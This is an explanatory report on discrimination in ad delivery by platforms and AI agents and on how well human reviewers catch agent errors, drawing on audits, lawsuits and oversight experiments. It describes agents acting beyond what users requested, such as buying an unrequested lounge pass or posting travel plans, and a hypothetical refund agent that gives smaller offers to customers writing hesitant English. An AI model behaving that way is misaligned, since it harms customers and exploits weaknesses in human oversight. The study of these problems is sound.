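Facebook offered tools that took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. Its owner, now called Meta, agreed to restrictions in a 2019 settlement with a fair housing group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later audit still found demographic bias in the tools.

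Meta has since limited the choice of audience further. Its guide for software developers, *Ads and Commerce*, describes a setting for housing, job and financial advertisements that removes these lookalike audiences, includes all genders and generally fixes the age range at 18 to 65 and over. An agent using that setting can't exclude women from the audience, but the platform still decides which people in that audience see the advertisement.

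### Equal interest at unequal prices

Delivery skew occurs when an advertisement reaches some groups more than others without the advertiser asking for it. It can occur even when the groups are equally interested. Suppose 2% of the men and 2% of the women who see the warehouse advertisement click on it, so 1,000 views bring 20 clicks from either group. But 1,000 views cost £5 for men and £8 for women, because more advertisers are competing for women's attention. A click then costs £0.25 from a man and £0.40 from a woman.

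An agent that minimises the cost of a click will spend its whole budget on men while they are cheaper to reach. With £1,000 it buys 200,000 views and gets 4,000 clicks. If the company insisted on equal numbers of views by men and women, the same money would buy about 77,000 from each and bring 3,077 clicks in total, 23% fewer. In practice, the price of men's views would rise as the agent bought more of them, so it might eventually start buying women's views, but only once men's had become just as expensive.

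In one experiment, an advertisement for careers in science and technology was meant to be neutral between the sexes, but it went disproportionately to men because women cost more to reach. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that competition between advertisers is one of the main causes of such skewed delivery. The other main causes are the platform's predictions about who will find an advertisement relevant and actual differences in how often groups respond.

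### Facebook's job advertisements and the 2022 settlement

The best-known field experiments date from 2019, before firms could hand campaigns to agents. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting. Advertisements for jobs in the timber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, according to Brody (2025) in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driving jobs was 75% Black. The advertiser's choices were the same for each job, so the differences came from the platform's response to the content of the advertisements.

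In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. They settled the case the same day. Under the terms described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to drop its lookalike tool for housing advertisements and build a system to reduce the skew in who saw them. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

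The new system works by changing bids. Facebook holds an auction for each chance to show an advertisement, and ranks the competitors by:

bid × estimated chance that the viewer acts + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf. Once a housing advertisement is running, the system compares the mix of people who have seen it with the mix who could have seen it, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. If men make up 50% of the potential audience's views but only 40% of the advertisement's views, the "variance" is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men. Of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit for estimated race.

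Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisements with and without the system. Using it reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons. But advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, both of the groups compared saw it less, so the system made delivery more equal partly by reducing it for both groups.

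The settlement's targets also leave gaps. They count views instead of people, so an advertisement that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times would count as perfectly equal. They also give small and large campaigns the same weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could in principle meet the target for race while leaving most views unadjusted. Imana and colleagues do not claim that it did. The outside reviewer could not easily have found out whether it did, because Meta paid for the review and supplied the data, and the reviewer ran no advertisements of its own.

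Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, apparently with weaker effects. The researchers labelled their hair product advertisement as housing, employment or credit. When it was labelled as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With the other two labels the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. The test used one advertisement and three repeats per label, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences were in the same direction in every repeat.

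### Rulings on who sees a job

Two European equality bodies have since found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminates. The Dutch case, decided in February 2025, relied on advertisements that the campaign group Global Witness had placed in several countries. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm. It also pointed out that it does not let advertisers target jobs by gender, but that did not address the complaint, which was about delivery.

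The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantaged one group without adequate justification. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected that ruling the following month, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

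In a similar case about education, the Equal Rights Center alleges that Meta steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public and non-profit universities towards white users. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C. refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but it accepted that hiding such steering could also break consumer protection law. This gives some support to the view that existing law is enough.

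These cases concern the platform rather than the firms that advertise on it, so they do not settle whether the logistics company would be liable if its own agent moved the budget towards men. The Dutch reasoning could plausibly extend to the company, which would also be using a system that might learn to stereotype people. The AI Act will treat the agent as high-risk, but the Act's oversight duties start only in December 2027.

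### The same advertisement with two goals

A more recent study shows how a campaign's goal can affect who sees it. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two campaigns with the same settings, except that Google's automated bidding maximised clicks in one and "conversions" in the other. A conversion was a second click, on a useful link within the website.

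Over 31 weeks in 2024, men accounted for 55.0% of the views in the campaign that maximised clicks and 48.6% in the one that maximised conversions. These shares exclude people whose sex Google could not infer. Men clicked on the advertisement more often in the first campaign, while women were slightly more likely to convert in the second. The researchers could not see inside Google's system, so they could not confirm that these patterns caused the difference in who saw the advertisement. Still, an employee who sets a campaign to maximise clicks may unknowingly change the proportion of men and women who see it.

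The skew was far smaller than in the Facebook experiments. People saw these advertisements after searching for business terms, so the platform had less freedom to guess who might be interested. Political advertisements can also be skewed. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) found that populist parties' advertisements in the 2024 European elections were more likely to reach men than women, even when the parties had not targeted either sex. The result held after the researchers accounted for content, competition and other targeting choices.

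Corpus and Koenecke also tried to correct the skew by giving men and women separate campaigns with equal budgets. Men's share of views in the clicks campaign fell from 55.0% to 52.2%. The remaining gap probably arose because women cost more to reach, so the same budget bought fewer views. In the conversions campaign, equal budgets overcorrected, raising men's share from 48.6% to 52.6%. An agent would need to keep adjusting the two budgets as prices changed, which is the sort of work agents do well.

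Separate campaigns, however, cost more and exclude people whose sex Google can't infer, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary. When the researchers included those people, men's share in the clicks campaign was 54.7%, hardly any improvement. In the United States, platforms also forbid advertisers to target job, housing and credit ads by sex, which stops a recruiter from excluding women but also keeps its agent from spending more to reach them.

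### Language models that judge relevance

Platforms increasingly use language models to judge whether an advertisement matches what someone searched for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested two such models at Microsoft. They paired searches such as "jobs for female" and "jobs for male" with the same engineering vacancy, which should get the same rating for both. They also tried "jobs for women" to check whether a change of wording alone affected the rating.

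Some of the comparisons followed common stereotypes, especially about gender and occupation. The evidence is limited because few people type such searches and one of the two models, GPT-4o, is now old. But a small difference in a relevance score can change the result of an auction, because the advertisement with the highest total wins.

Both models also gave different ratings when the researchers translated a search and its advertisement into another language or changed only the advertiser's name. A well-known retailer and a well-known job site generally got higher ratings than their rivals. Someone who searches in Finnish might therefore see different vacancies from someone who makes the same search in English, and a small employer might reach fewer applicants than a famous one advertising the same job.

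### Unequal words, offers and service

An agent can also treat people differently after they have seen the advertisement. Suppose a shop lets its agent offer between £10 and £40 in compensation for a late delivery. The agent learns that customers who write in hesitant English usually accept the first offer, so it offers them £10 and everyone else £40. If 60% of customers born abroad and 20% of other customers write this way, the average offer is £22 for customers born abroad and £34 for the others, even though the agent has no record of where anyone was born.

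Tests with invented customers suggest that models respond to group membership. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked models for product suggestions for people of different races and genders and found significant disparities. But a different suggestion isn't always worse for the customer. She may want a shampoo for curly hair, while being steered to a more expensive phone contract would harm her.

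Bias can also affect which people appear in advertisements. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) gave models pairs of advertisements that were identical except for the race and gender of the person shown, and asked which was more persuasive. The models that could see the images consistently favoured the ones showing white people, often citing qualities such as elegance. An agent that used such a model to shortlist images might discard pictures of Black people before any customer responded to them.

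*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) identified 506 cases of bias in everyday decisions, across all 17 areas of life it examined. The cases show that bias can occur in many kinds of decision, but not how common it is, because the researchers were searching for it. These studies also used hypothetical people, so they cannot show how often real shops' agents make worse offers to real customers.

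Another difficulty is that a model can describe unfair treatment without endorsing it. In a scenario from *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), two customers with matching orders and account histories each report a missing dining table to a luxury furniture shop. The model has to say which resolution each customer is most likely to get in the real world. An honest answer might be that shops treat one of them worse. A refund agent that uses this prediction as its decision discriminates, so a good test should also have the model say what each customer ought to get.

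### What a conversation gives away

Customers often tell a chatbot things that no order form would ask for. For example, a customer might ask for delivery after Friday prayers and a mattress that is easy to get up from after surgery. Those requests reveal her probable religion and something about her health, both of which are special category data.

The ICO is concerned that advertising systems may combine conversations with behaviour and other signals to infer facts that people never stated and wouldn't expect the system to work out. It also says people should be able to understand how their messages affect what they see.

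Such inferences are harder to find than labels in a customer database, because a model can react to a mention of prayers without storing the word "Muslim". The shop could search its records for religious labels, find none, and still have an agent that makes different offers to Muslim customers. The ICO does see a possible benefit in some new systems, which may need less personal information. An agent could choose a mattress advertisement because the conversation is about mattresses and ignore everything else the customer says.

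### Why the advertisement itself reveals nothing

A lawyer can find the false promise about back pain by reading the mattress advertisement. Finding skew in who sees the warehouse advertisement requires counting the viewers in each group and comparing them with the people who could have seen it. Its wording is the same whether it reaches 5,000 women or 500, and a record that one particular man saw it does not show how many people in each group did.

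Firms often lack the data for this. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an advertisement. Imana and colleagues got around this by building audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and arranging them so that viewers' locations indicated their race. A logistics company is unlikely to do anything similar. It could buy data on people's characteristics from a broker, but Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

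Even figures on sex may be incomplete. Suppose a platform reports 5,500 male viewers, 4,500 female viewers and 6,000 whose sex it doesn't know. Men are 55% of the known viewers, but their share of all viewers could be anywhere from 34% to 72%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the company can't confirm that the campaign was balanced.

Data protection rules restrict the collection of information about race, religion and health. These rules protect people from misuse of the information, but they can also prevent a firm from checking whether its agent treats people fairly. One solution is for the platform or an independent auditor to hold the sensitive data and give the firm only totals for each group.

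### Does uneven delivery reflect real interest?

In its defence, Meta says it shows people the advertisements most relevant to them. If men are more likely to want warehouse work, showing the vacancy equally to both sexes wastes money and gives many women an advertisement they don't care about. Corpus and Koenecke cite research arguing that, when groups respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery would make even a perfectly accurate system perform worse. This seems a good enough reason to accept some skew in advertisements for mattresses or football boots.

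But real differences in interest rarely justify as much skew as optimisation can produce. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women would click on the warehouse advertisement, and views cost the same for both. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, a third of the people who would click are women. Yet an agent that minimises the cost per click will show the advertisement only to men, because a click from a woman costs twice as much.

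Skew can also have causes other than users' interests. In the earlier example, men and women were equally interested, and only the price of reaching them differed. Brody cites an experiment in which researchers ran the same job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn and found significant gender bias only on Facebook. If interest alone determined delivery, the results should have been more similar, although the two platforms also have different users. The Google campaigns suggest that which gender appears more interested depends on the measure, since men looked more interested by clicks and women by conversions.

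For jobs, housing and credit, there is also an argument from principle. Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case against Meta in Washington, points to a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railway dining. The court held that a railway could not justify refusing a passenger service on the grounds that "on the average, persons like him are served". Likewise, a woman who wants warehouse work is just as entitled to hear about it even if other women don't want it. This argument is persuasive when missing an advertisement means missing an opportunity, but much weaker when the advertisement is for football boots.

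### An audit of the warehouse campaign

An auditor could begin by measuring women's share at each stage. Suppose women are 50% of the adults who live near the warehouse, 45% of the audience the agent selected, and 30% of the people who saw the advertisement. The agent's selection then accounts for 5 percentage points of the shortfall and delivery for the other 15. The auditor should count people rather than views, because showing the advertisement repeatedly to the same few women would inflate women's share of views.

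The next step is to find out whether the agent or the platform caused the skew in delivery. The company could randomly divide 40 towns into two groups. In the first, the agent would move money to the cheapest clicks every hour, and in the second it would follow a fixed schedule, with the platform's optimisation unchanged. If women were 30% of viewers in the first group and 43% in the second, the agent's hourly changes would probably have caused most of the skew. If they were 30% in both, changing the agent's instructions would achieve little, and the company would have to switch platforms or persuade this one to correct the skew.

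To test the defence that women are less interested, the auditor would compare prices and responses for women and men. If 1,000 female viewers produce as many suitable applications as 1,000 male viewers, a lack of interest cannot explain why fewer women saw the advertisement. If they produce half as many, women would still make up a third of applicants when equal numbers of women and men see it. A much lower share in the actual campaign would mean that delivery had widened the gap beyond what the difference in interest explains.

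Auditors need a different test for offers and prices. An auditor could send the shop's agent 300 pairs of complaints about late deliveries, identical except that one customer's name or style of English suggests she was born abroad. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should also send pairs in which both customers appear to belong to the same group but use slightly different words. If the average gap in compensation is £12 between groups and £1 within them, random variation and sensitivity to wording are unlikely to explain the larger gap.

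## Can human reviewers catch what agents get wrong?

An auditor who sends an agent 300 matched pairs of complaints knows what to look for, but a shop's ordinary reviewer has to notice the few errors in a day's output that is nearly all correct. The CMA's advice to keep a human in the loop protects customers only if the reviewer sees a faulty case and recognises the fault. Many firms already depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

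### How many cases someone must read

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of an agent's conversations, and a reviewer reads n of them chosen at random. The chance that all n are free of the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty conversation, this must be 5% or less, so:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Fault rate | Conversations to read | Hours at two minutes each | Conversations if reviewers miss half the faults |
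|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 999 | 59,914 |

An agent that handles 50,000 conversations a day with a fault rate of 0.1% makes 50 mistakes a day. One person working seven hours a day needs about 14 days to read 2,995 conversations, and the agent makes about 700 more mistakes in that time. Fifteen people could read them in a day. At £20 an hour, the review would cost about £2,000, which a retailer with that many conversations can afford.

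As with the shop's wrong refusals, a sample is most useful when the mistakes share a cause. If the 50 mistakes are unrelated, the sample will contain about three of them, and reviewing it won't help correct the other 47.

The last column of the table uses the same formula with p/2 in place of p, because a reviewer who misses half the faults finds them at half the rate. A clean sample is also less reassuring when reviewers miss faults, because finding none in 2,995 conversations suggests a fault rate below 0.1% only if the reviewer would have recognised one.

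### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone with people overseeing an agent. The study used 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

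Averaged across the designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when acting alone and 85% of the time when overseeing an agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their figures show a higher avoidance rate with oversight for ten, the same rate (100%) for four and a lower rate for two.

Some of the improvement was probably due to the agent. In an earlier test with nobody watching, Operator avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers did worst on those five.

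| Manipulative design | Avoided it alone | Avoided it as overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Misleading demand to register | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the figures are rough. But these are the cases an approval gate would send to a person, and overseers avoided the manipulation in only about half of them.

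In interviews, several participants admitted they had looked only at what the agent selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." People also reported noticing manipulative designs slightly less often when overseeing the agent than when working alone.

Operator was acting as a personal agent, and the danger came from the sellers' websites, so a shop can't use these percentages to predict how well its staff would check a refund agent. Their attention would probably narrow in the same way, though. A reviewer who reads that the agent refused a refund because 30 days had passed may count the days without asking whether the limit should have been 60. But a paid reviewer should know the returns policy far better than these participants knew the websites.

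### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands one by one. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

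Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were working on somebody else's project, so they may have taken less care than a shop's staff would with the shop's money. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since most testers approved the command even when they were fresh. If a refund reviewer recognised faults at the same 13.6% rate, they would have to read about 22,000 conversations instead of the 2,995 in the table, which would take 734 hours.

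Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The rejections suggest that users read the plans, but they don't measure how well users spot errors, because rejecting a plan can be a matter of taste.

More requests for approval could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who clicks through a malicious request after 300 harmless ones with a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each carefully. A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time pressure, fatigue or overload made them give up reading the information they were shown.

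People can miss an agent's overreach even in everyday actions, which may be easier to judge than computer commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

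That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many travellers would welcome. Without the call, the share falls to 32%. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. People were better at judging these requests than Anthropic's testers were at spotting dangerous commands, perhaps because each request described its consequences in plain words.

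Reducing the number of requests didn't help in Yan's experiment. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten. These people let through 46% of the unrequested actions and were no more careful than people who decided on all 18. The session lasted only minutes, though, and fatigue might matter more over a working day.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Yan recruited some of this group later, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Still, a manager who sets every permission to "ask" only defers the decisions to someone who may have less time to consider them.

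### Mistakes that look like finished work

An overseer may also have to judge work that the agent has already completed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the checks provided, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%) and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed.

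Skill and time mattered more than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of eleven (9%). With so few cases, the true drop could be much smaller.

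In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

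People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a form of automation bias that a detailed log could make worse. A refund agent's log might show that it checked the purchase date, looked up the policy and applied the limit in a sensible order, even though the limit was wrong.

The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another twelve people. Participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A firm that judged the new interface by reviewers' speed and confidence would wrongly conclude that the interface had solved the problem of missed errors.

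### Green's review of 41 policies

Doubts about human oversight are older than today's agents. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Green concluded that people could not reliably provide that oversight, so the policies created a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms did.

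Green proposed "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and the public would then review both. Public review makes little sense for a shoe shop's refund agent, but the evidence requirement is easier to apply. A shop that advertises a human in the loop could be expected to know what share of wrongly refused refunds that person catches.

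Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

### Rare faults

Reviewers in these experiments met faults far more often than most reviewers of a good agent would. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe similar increases across many tasks. They attribute the increases mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target, and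 cite studies in which radiologists and security officers showed the same pattern as novices.

Checking a refund against a written policy isn't much like searching a picture, and a reviewer who works through a checklist may be less affected. But suppose the effect does carry over, and a shop's agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, 200 of them wrongly. Reviewers check every refusal and miss 10% of the errors, so 20 customers lose out. A better agent makes only 20 wrong refusals, but reviewers miss 35% of them, so seven customers lose out instead of 20. The reviewers' work then helps 13 customers a month, down from 180, and a manager may reasonably ask whether to keep paying for it.

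### How to catch more

The easiest improvement is to review the conversations where mistakes are most likely. If all 50 of the retailer's daily mistakes are among 2,500 refusals, the mistake rate there is 2%, and a reviewer needs to read only 149 refusals, which takes about five hours instead of 100. The retailer should still read some other conversations at random, because it may be wrong about where the mistakes are.

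Software can help select cases for human review. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes instructions for comparing an agent's refunds, cancellations and refusals with company policy. The test flags cases where a customer's persistence led the agent to break policy in the customer's favour. Like an approval gate on large payouts, it misses wrongful refusals, so a shop would need a second test to catch them.

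Reviewers can also use complaints to choose which conversations to read. If 5% of the conversations that lead to a complaint contain a fault, reading 59 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. But a complaint doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. *CARE* (2026), which deals with agents in live customer service, doesn't consider low satisfaction, a long conversation or a request for a human enough to confirm a defect. Complaints also miss cases where the customer believed a false excuse.

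Planted errors, which show whether reviewers are still paying attention, may also help reviewers find real faults. Airport security uses them, projecting fictitious weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and telling screeners at once when they find one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays, with feedback on the planted ones, helped the students find more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms.

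The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the ones people had to find. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. A shop that plants only miscounted return periods may therefore make its reviewers better at catching that mistake but no better at noticing an invented fee.

Other attempts to improve detection have been less successful. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to include short periods when targets were frequent and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

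Adding a second reviewer doubles the cost of review. If each reviewer independently catches half the faults, together they catch 75%. They catch fewer if they tend to miss the same faults, which can happen with two people just as it can with two AI models.

Rewards might help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. A shop that paid reviewers for each refusal they overturned would have to check that they weren't also overturning correct refusals.

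Training probably matters most when it teaches the task itself, given how much better the advanced programmers did, though Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents erodes such skill. Reviewers also need the right information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes having access to the relevant cues from noticing them. Even a skilled and alert reviewer won't know that "offer ends tonight" is false without access to the mattress company's price calendar.

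### Evidence from customer service

Most of these experiments involve coding, web browsing or visual search. Comparable measurements of people who review customer service agents are hard to find, and there seems to be little on marketing either.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) is one of the studies closest to this question. Support-quality assessors read 674 answers that an agent had drafted for real customer conversations and commented on the problems. The researchers set aside complaints about greetings and phrasing and turned the rest into 14 candidate checks for recurring errors. They kept a check only if the agent failed it more than 5% of the time and clearly more often than human staff did.

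This is a good use of reviewers because a check based on a few hundred answers can then run on every conversation. A random sample of 674 also has a 95% chance of including an example of any given fault that occurs in at least 0.45% of answers. But the assessors' comments don't cover errors they overlooked, so the study doesn't measure how good they were at finding errors.

### What to approve beforehand and what to review afterwards

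Having a reviewer approve actions in advance suits actions that are few, hard to undo and possible to judge from the documents the reviewer has. If actions are numerous and reversible, or their faults appear only when someone compares many cases, reviewing patterns is more suitable.

| Agent's task | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new health claim | Approval beforehand | A lawyer can compare it with the evidence |
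| Sending a debt to a collector | Approval beforehand | Mistakes are hard to undo |
| Starting a campaign | Approval of the plan | One decision governs thousands of later ones |
| Refusing small refunds | Samples afterwards, sorted by the rule applied | Mistakes often share a cause, and the shop can still pay |
| Choosing who sees a job advertisement | Totals for each group | No single view reveals the skew |
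| Changing bids every hour | Spending limits and regular totals | Nobody could read each change |

Small refunds are a borderline case. A shop that refuses ten a day can have someone decide each one properly, but a shop that refuses 2,500 a day can't do so cheaply.

Companies that supply agents are moving in a similar direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major platforms now offer more than simple approval or rejection. Amazon's platform lets a firm ask a person to approve or reject an action, or hand over control so the person can change the action or add information. Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

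Sending only uncertain actions to people requires an agent that can detect its own uncertainty. An agent that is confidently wrong about the returns policy won't send the case to a reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A shop that compared the two on accuracy alone could choose the one that needs about a third more review.

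### A trial in refund departments

Several retailers could settle much of this by randomly assigning their reviewers to three groups for six months, with equal hours for each. The first group would see each of the agent's refusals and approve or reject it. The second would decide each case before seeing the agent's answer. The third would review fewer refusals, selected as likely to be wrong and mixed with planted errors, and would use the log to trace any common cause of the errors they found.

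Experienced staff would separately decide a random sample of all refusals without knowing what the agent or the reviewers had decided. The main result would be the share of wrongly refused customers in each group who got their money within two weeks.

The trial would need about 390 wrong refusals per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a share of 50% from one of 60%. If one refusal in ten is wrong, the experienced staff would have to decide about 3,900 cases per group, which takes 260 hours at four minutes each. If one in a hundred is wrong, they would need 2,600 hours per group, and the retailers would probably have to rely more on planted errors. Each group would also need many reviewers, so that one unusually careful person couldn't determine the result.

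The sixth month matters more than the first, since a new procedure may keep people alert for a while. If the first group still caught most wrong refusals by then, a rule requiring approval might be worthwhile. If it caught one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the rule would produce little more than a record of approvals.

In a marketing version of the test, a company could hide ten false deadlines among 1,000 advertisements awaiting approval and give half of the reviewers access to the price calendar. If only the reviewers with the calendar caught the false deadlines, the others missed them because they lacked information. If both groups missed them, better information wouldn't be enough, and the company should leave this check to software.
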